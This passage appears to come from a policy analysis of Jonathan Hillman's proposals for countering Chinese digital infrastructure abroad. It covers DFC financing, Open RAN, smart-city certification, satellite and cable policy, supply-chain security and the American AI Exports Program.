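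Congress tried to make the DFC less cautious about risk. The chief risk officer, whose job was to limit risk, must now also increase the agency's tolerance for it. The DFC can also guarantee an entire loan, whereas the 2018 act required the other parties to bear at least 20 percent of the risk. But the new law requires extra notices to Congress for equity deals, and Akhter (2026), in *American Power, Half-Built*, concluded that Congress had widened the agency's reach while still requiring it to be cautious.

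Congress may have made it harder to help projects get started. The old wording of the law already let the DFC give companies technical assistance and did not restrict that help to existing investments. DFRLab welcomed the new wording, which lets the DFC assist companies after it has invested in them. The DFC can still pay for feasibility studies, but small internet providers often need training and advice before any lender will consider them. Goodman and Hillman wanted the G7 to fill this same gap in project preparation.

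Private investors are unlikely to make up for a cautious DFC. Kennedy and Kucik (2026) point out in *Why America Struggles to Compete on Global Infrastructure* that many of the projects that matter most to American strategy do not meet investors' usual standards for returns. These projects are expensive, slow to pay off and exposed to political risk. If so, funding them requires the DFC to accept lower returns than private investors would. But the DFC keeps what its new equity fund earns, and DFRLab warns that this may lead it to start looking for profitable deals.

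### Does competing with China put borrowers off?

A bigger DFC could also shift its focus away from poor countries. The Center for Global Development worries that the DFC's limited staff will spend their time on national security deals in richer countries, where private money is easier to find.

Sankaran and Ford (2025) go further in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy. They would keep the DFC out of high-income countries altogether, and they opposed a proposal to ban the agency from any involvement with Chinese-funded projects. They argue that trying to force countries to break with Beijing is coercive and almost certain to fail.

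The law that Congress passed a month later is narrower than the ban they feared. It bars the DFC from projects that China operates, controls or manages, unless the president grants a waiver. The restriction does not seem to cover a private operator that merely uses Huawei equipment, so the DFC could lend that operator money to buy new equipment from another supplier.

Hillman prefers attractive offers to warnings and agrees with much of this objection. None of his three requests would require borrowers to give up Chinese equipment. If the DFC did require this, the objection would apply fully, because borrowers would have to pay to replace working networks and the cheap loan might not cover the cost.

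### *The Higher Road* and the rest of the government

Earlier versions of several of Hillman's proposals appear in *The Higher Road*, a 2019 CSIS report by a task force on global infrastructure. Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, and Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, chaired the task force. Goodman and Runde directed the project, and Hillman edited the report with Erol Yayboke, according to CSIS's summary. The members broadly agreed, but not all of them endorsed every recommendation, so the report does not necessarily represent Hillman's own views. The construction company Bechtel and the technology company IBM helped pay for the report, and both could gain from more American spending on infrastructure.

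The task force wanted the DFC to lead an international fund for digital networks, transport and energy. Countries that took its money would agree to standards such as open contracts and life-cycle costing. The task force also proposed that the DFC give $200 million to the Currency Exchange Fund, which lets investors lend in a borrower's own currency. Such loans would help a mobile operator whose customers pay in shillings, because a fall in the shilling makes a dollar loan harder to repay. Finally, the task force asked the DFC to steer $50 billion of American pension money, about as much as the DFC's whole portfolio today, into developing countries' infrastructure over five years.

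CSIS's *Taking the Higher Road*, a review published a year later, welcomed the creation of the DFC and the Blue Dot Network but found that critical work remained to make them operational. Hillman moderated CSIS's public discussion with Barshefsky and Hadley about the strategy's first year.

When the task force met, the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, did not have enough board members to approve deals above $10 million, and $40 billion of transactions were waiting. In his 2021 essay, Hillman reported that for ten sectors, including telecommunications, the bank had reduced the share of a product that must be made in America. He expected this to widen the range of projects the bank could support, which makes sense for network equipment with parts from many countries. However, each dollar of lending may support fewer American jobs.

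Hillman also wanted more commercial officers, the Commerce Department staff who help American companies sell abroad, including some with technology backgrounds. He testified that China has 10 to 40 government representatives in Africa for every American commercial officer there. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes Chinese government representatives in general but leaves out US diplomats who aren't commercial officers. Still, the task force had counted fewer than two dozen commercial officers in Africa and the Middle East. The need for them has probably grown since the Trump administration closed USAID and cut the State Department's staff in 2025. The DFC needs to find deals abroad, where it has only a very small presence.

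In a 2021 essay, Hillman called for a "point person" for global connectivity at the National Security Council to coordinate the agencies. The task force had proposed a stronger role, a deputy director of the National Economic Council who could settle disputes between agencies. The task force's proposal seems better suited to the problem, because an official who can only call meetings cannot make the DFC finance a network that the State Department considers urgent. Coordination was still poor in March 2025, when the Council on Foreign Relations primer described a "balkanized set of agencies" with no common investment strategy.

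His cheapest proposal was for the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US government, to assess how the world's telecommunications networks might develop over ten years and publish an unclassified version. The task force had suggested a similar assessment for all kinds of infrastructure, including a list of projects and a judgment about which were vital to the United States. Such a list would help in deciding which Chinese projects to contest and which to welcome, a question Hillman's 2019 essay left open. Foreign governments that distrust American warnings might ignore the published version, but the DFC and American companies could use it to decide where to look for deals.

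## Alternatives by technology: standards, trusted vendors and affordable products

A cheap loan helps a government avoid Chinese equipment only if non-Chinese companies sell a suitable alternative. In 2021 Hillman proposed a separate measure for each of the main digital technologies, because the United States is weak in some and strong in others. No large American company sells a complete mobile network that rivals Huawei's. American companies lead in cloud computing and satellite internet, where the problem is getting them to serve poor countries.

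### Mobile networks and Open RAN

The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network that connects to phones. Radio units on masts send and receive signals, and a baseband unit turns those signals into data. In a conventional network, one company makes both and links them through a proprietary interface, so an operator with Huawei radios also needs Huawei baseband units.

Open RAN replaces that private connection with one built to a published specification, so one company's radio can work with another's baseband. It can also move the baseband's work into software running on ordinary servers. Hillman saw an opportunity here for the United States, whose companies are leading suppliers of the software and chips involved. An American firm could sell its part of the network without making radios, and an operator could replace one supplier while keeping the rest of its equipment.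 More trusted vendors could then compete for each part.

Chinese suppliers can use an open connection too. China Mobile helped found the O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, and a Chinese radio that follows them would fit as well as any other, so governments still have to decide which suppliers to trust.

When an operator buys from several suppliers, somebody also has to make the parts work together. A company that sells the whole network does this itself. When calls drop on a mixed network, the radio maker and the software maker can blame each other. Hillman expected small operators to lack the expertise for this work and large ones to lack the patience, and he thought some would pay more to deal with a single vendor. The burden is heaviest for small operators in poor countries, who are the customers he most wants to win.

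Hillman proposed an international academy that would train foreign operators and share specifications for combinations of equipment that had passed tests. The specifications may be worth more than the training. If testing a combination costs $2 million (an invented figure), twenty operators who each run their own tests spend $40 million, while twenty who share one tested design spend $2 million in total. Operators who copy a design give up some choice, but they can still replace a single part later.

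In April 2024, the leaders of the United States, Japan and the Philippines promised at least $8 million for Open RAN trials and an Asia Open RAN Academy in Manila. The academy resembles Hillman's proposal, though the idea may not have come from him.

Hillman thought Open RAN could take several years to a decade to mature, which means by 2031 at the latest. Whether he was right depends on what counts as mature. Signal Integrity Journal's *Open RAN Forecast Revised Up* quotes Stefan Pongratz of the research firm Dell'Oro, who separates three things that people often call Open RAN.

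| Change | What it involves | Major role in later 5G and early 6G? |
|---|---|---|
| Open RAN | Published connections between the parts | Likely |
| Cloud RAN | Baseband software on general-purpose servers | Less likely |
| Multi-vendor RAN | Radios and basebands from different companies | Unlikely |

Hillman's argument depends on multi-vendor networks. Tomás (2026) reported in *Dell'Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand* that in February 2026 Dell'Oro cut its forecast for these networks' share of the market by 2030 from a range of 5 to 10 percent to under 5 percent. Network software that runs on ordinary servers has also spread more slowly than expected, because it still cannot match purpose-built equipment on performance, power use and cost.

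Open RAN sales since the O-RAN Alliance began in 2018 are approaching $10 billion, but the market is becoming more concentrated in several regions, according to Microwave Journal's *Open RAN Is Stabilizing*. Established suppliers can offer open connections as a feature of their own complete networks, and Dell'Oro expects most operators to keep buying radios and basebands from the same company, according to ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued*. Blackman (2026) writes in *Tuesday (telco diary)* that the industry's aim has moved from a wider choice of suppliers toward standard connections. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung held 96 percent of the world market in the first half of 2026, according to Shabeer (2026) in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*.

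Smaller suppliers do win some large orders. Airspan, a Florida company, will supply radios across Rakuten Mobile's network in Japan. Fierce Network's *Despite 2025 turbulence, open RAN poised for a 2026 surge* treats the deal as a sign of progress. But Rakuten operates in a rich country, so the contract is weak evidence of what a small African operator could manage.

The open connection is arriving roughly on Hillman's schedule, but it has not brought the wider choice of vendors he hoped for. He identified the obstacle in 2021, but training does little to address it. A poor country that wants to avoid Huawei and ZTE still mostly has to choose among Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung and pay their prices.

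### A certificate for cities

Chinese companies had exported smart city products to more than 100 countries by the time Hillman testified. They sell surveillance and policing systems as "safe cities" and offer low prices and loans that can make a system seem to pay for itself. Hikvision and Huawei lead, followed by Dahua and ZTE.

Hillman saw an opportunity in the failures he had described in Kenya and Pakistan, for which he cited a 2019 Bloomberg investigation by Sheridan Prasso. He testified that, besides the rising crime and broken cameras, some street cameras in Pakistan contained hidden hardware. In his 2021 CSIS essay, he added that experience in the two countries pointed to problems with data security.

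The crime figures are the weakest part of this case. Crime might have risen further without the cameras, or police might have recorded more of it because they had cameras. Broken cameras and hidden hardware are better evidence because they are faults regardless of the crime rate. But a mayor who learns of them might ask Huawei for a stricter maintenance contract rather than switch vendors.

Hillman wanted the United States and its allies to offer a "Sustainable City" certificate, based on commercial viability, energy efficiency, social safeguards and data security. A certified city could receive money and technical help, and certified companies could receive priority when they bid for work there. For example, a city that wanted sensors to manage traffic would accept limits on how the police used the data and, in return, get help paying for the system.

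The bargain would appeal most to cities that never wanted intrusive surveillance. A mayor who wants to track opponents would lose the feature he is paying for, so only generous aid would change his mind. Giving certified companies priority also means fewer bidders, which could raise the price and use up some of the aid.

Hillman also hoped that smart city projects in Charlotte, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh would help American companies sell abroad, and he wanted the State and Commerce Departments to send American mayors on a tour to describe them. Mayors can explain what went wrong more credibly than salesmen can. But a city with frequent power cuts can copy only some of what Las Vegas has done.

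The certificate does not seem to have become a working scheme. The closest equivalent is the Blue Dot Network, which has not yet certified a city's cameras or traffic system.

### Cloud computing, satellites and cables

Chinese cloud providers are behind American ones, but they have state financing and can bundle their services with the data center itself. China also promotes rules that help its providers by requiring companies to keep data inside a country. In 2021, Africa had 17 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data center capacity. The first providers to build there may keep their customers, because switching clouds is expensive.

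Hillman proposed that Washington work with companies and charities on pilot projects that would combine cloud services, hardware and training. A country that joined might get a small data center and trained engineers, and in exchange let more data cross its borders.

American companies have expanded without such pilots, at least in larger markets. By April 2026, at least two US cloud providers were offering customers in Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries a service that hides their data even from the provider, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Kenya, where the Microsoft and G42 data center fell through, is closer to the kind of market Hillman had in mind. He was right that such places need extra help, but one failed project cannot show whether his pilots would have been enough.

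China's niche in the satellite market is selling developing countries their own satellites. For about $250 million, most of it on credit, a country gets a communications satellite, ground stations and training. At least nine countries had bought or were buying one by early 2021. Several of the satellites had trouble at launch or in operation, and many of the buyers struggled financially.

The United States has an opening in satellite internet from low-earth orbit, between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up. SpaceX and its competitors need thousands of satellites to cover the world, but these pass over poor countries as well as rich ones, and connecting a village takes little equipment on the ground. Companies still need landing rights, a government's permission to offer the service in its territory. Governments may refuse in order to protect a state telephone company, or because traffic that passes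 directly between satellites is harder to monitor. Hillman wanted American diplomats to help companies get permission and development banks to help poor customers pay.

The US has pursued this diplomacy, though with more pressure than Hillman described. In 2025 US embassies reportedly urged several governments to approve Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Lesotho licensed it that April, days after President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on the country's goods. A license won through pressure may not last once the pressure ends, and such tactics give other governments a reason to prefer a Chinese satellite network.

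A license does not make the service affordable either. In a hypothetical example, a terminal costs $360 and lasts five years, and the service costs $44 a month. The connection then costs $50 a month, a third of the income of a household that earns $150. If 25 households share it through a school or clinic, each pays $2, though sharing would slow the connection. A development bank could pay the full cost of one shared connection in each of 10,000 villages for $6 million a year. The same money would reach far fewer households if the bank subsidized them one at a time.

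Hillman's proposals for undersea cables focused on administrative barriers. In a decade, China had gone from depending on foreign companies to having the fourth-largest supplier, but the United States and its allies still dominated the industry. In his essay, Hillman called for a single federal contact point for cable planning, so that companies would not have to deal with several agencies on their own. He also wanted the State Department to work harder to remove obstacles to laying and repairing cables abroad.

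The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules in August 2025 that aim to speed up licensing and keep Chinese companies out. The rules improve one agency's part of the process, whereas Hillman wanted one office to guide applicants through all of it. His request to the State Department matters more to developing countries, because many of their delays start outside the United States. Singapore's requirements, for example, held up the cable that Palau was waiting for. A better-organized US government could not have waived those requirements, but a diplomat could have asked Singapore to do so.

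### Two routes to a standard

Technical standards determine which products work together and what they are allowed to do. In a late 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, Hillman described two ways to set them. Governments and companies can negotiate them in international organizations, or a company can sell so much of its product that the rest of the world adopts whatever standards the product uses. He said the Chinese excel at the second method.

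Hillman's 2021 proposals included both international standards and affordable products, although he did not divide them into these two categories. He wanted the United States and Europe to do more at the International Telecommunication Union than elect the American candidate. He proposed that they promote socially responsible standards for AI surveillance and block Chinese proposals to give governments more control over the internet.

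For surveillance technology, sales probably matter more than standards. The International Telecommunication Union's technical standards are mostly voluntary, and agreement on better principles will not make a city replace a Chinese system it has already bought. A standard can still influence the next purchase if a loan or certification depends on meeting it. The Sustainable City scheme would have given American negotiators a way to influence such purchases, so it is regrettable that nobody built it.

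Hillman's proposed digital trade deal would have used binding commitments between governments to limit data localization (rules that keep data inside a country), support responsible use of technologies such as AI, and make trade easier for small businesses. But in October 2023 the United States withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for rules protecting the flow of data across borders. It has since sought promises on data from individual countries in tariff talks, such as those with Indonesia in 2025.

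The case for open data flows has become stronger in one respect. In 2026 Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centers in the region, and banks and payment systems failed. CNAS researchers blame part of the damage on Emirati rules that kept companies from storing copies abroad, though they accept that the most sensitive data should stay in the country. A government might reasonably conclude that it needs a copy in a country it trusts, but American cloud companies would like data to move more freely than that.

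Hillman also asked Congress for more money for tools such as Tor and Signal, which help dissidents get around censorship and communicate securely.

### The 2025 task force and trusted supply

In 2021 Hillman wrote mainly about what developing countries would buy, but by 2025 he was writing about where the United States gets the parts for its own AI data centers.

Hillman directed a Council on Foreign Relations task force and wrote its November 2025 report, *U.S. Economic Security* (Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues). Justin Muzinich, a former deputy treasury secretary, led the group with Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and James Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive. The members endorsed the report's general direction, "though not necessarily every finding and recommendation." Its proposals are therefore the group's, and Hillman may not agree with each one.

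The group found that American AI had enough money, since private investors had put $109 billion into it in 2024. But it worried about supplies, because the United States got about 30 percent of its printed circuit boards and 70 percent of its rare earths from China, along with many of the chemicals used to make chips. The group proposed paying companies to make more of these at home.

| Input | Public cost | Expected private investment | Jobs supported |
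|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for making chips | $3 billion | Up to $17 billion | 15,600 |
| Assembly of server circuit boards | $900 million | $1.6 billion | Up to 8,200 |
| Substrates that connect chips to boards | $750 million | Over $2 billion | Up to 14,000 |

These estimates draw on work by the consulting firm McKinsey, which had a staff member on the task force. They depend on the assumption that companies would not have invested without public help. If half of the chemical plants would have gone ahead without it, each public dollar would bring in less than $3 of new private money instead of almost $6.

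The group's report keeps some of Hillman's earlier ideas. Muzinich and colleagues wrote that export controls can slow a rival only temporarily, and that the United States has to stay ahead in performance and adoption. They also warned that China's focus on practical uses of AI could give it cheap products to sell around the world. Still, they asked for harsher penalties for breaking export controls, and for the government to finish an investigation that might lead it to ban some Chinese parts from American data centers. The second request is compatible with Hillman's earlier support for bans at home.

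Speaking for himself in the interview, Hillman said the United States should not try to make everything. He wanted more production at home and among "trusted sources of supply." When the host asked whether countries such as Vietnam, Malaysia or Indonesia could qualify, he said the group had named partners for particular strengths, such as Japan for chemicals, but he offered no general test. He also cited a single company in Finland that makes a mirror for quantum computers. He thought relying on one company was unsafe, even in a close partner country.

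In the argument over Huawei, trust had meant something narrower, that a supplier would not let a hostile state into the network. The Finnish company is a risk only because it might stop delivering. A country can also be trustworthy for one purpose and not for another. The task force wanted American companies to make more circuit boards in Malaysia, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), listed Malaysia among five countries where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass American chips on to others.

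In August 2026, the US State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

### The American AI Exports Program

Hillman's cloud pilots would have matched Huawei's complete packages on a small scale. The Trump administration is now trying to match them more broadly through the American AI Exports Program, which follows an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Although the program isn't Hillman's, it tests whether complete American packages can compete.

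Under the American AI Exports Program, companies form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package, which includes computing hardware, data, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for a particular sector. The International Trade Administration called for proposals in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that the program received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, and that officials worried they lacked the staff to follow through.

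On November 16 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia and renamed the program American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence". US officials abroad will offer the consortia's packages from a menu. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the benefits of selection as priority in government talks, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, and selection does not come with a contract, as Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes.

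None of these benefits directly lowers the price. A referral may lead to a cheaper loan, but the lender still has to agree. The program therefore matches the convenience of a Chinese offer better than its low price.

The program may also help companies that do not need it. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The program would add most in markets that a company had considered and rejected, but a list of existing packages does little to identify them.

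Some buyers may not want a complete American package at any price. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri wrote for CNAS that governments want control over their own AI. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined this control as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Governments fear that Washington could read their data or order a company to switch off their service.

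Scanlon and Chilukuri suggested four remedies. The program could help pay for technology that hides data from the cloud provider. It could offer backup across borders so that a service survives an attack, and include open-weight models, which buyers can download and run on their own machines. It could also favor consortia that give local companies a real role.

These remedies address different fears. Hiding data from the provider prevents snooping, but the provider can still turn the service off. A downloaded model keeps working if the American company withdraws, though the buyer still needs chips to run it. Local partners may matter most politically. Honduras describes its AI platform in terms of national ownership, although an American company, MeetKai of California, built it through the state telephone company.

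The new chip rule has the opposite effect. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but companies based in the United States can avoid the requirement by reporting on what they do. An Indonesian company that wants to build its own data center therefore faces a delay that an American company building there can avoid. For security reasons, the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep the chips from Chinese users. But the rule makes renting from an American company the easiest choice for buyers, which creates the dependence that many governments say they want to avoid.

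Since November 30, the U.S. Department of Commerce has let companies apply for help with a single deal and supply only the parts the customer needs, rather than a complete package. It calls this option an "on-demand" consortium. A country that already has a data center, or wants a local company to run one, can buy the rest. This is closer to Hillman's approach of starting with what buyers want, and it may be more useful than the menu. The first packages are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell from their sales whether buyers will choose them over Chinese ones.
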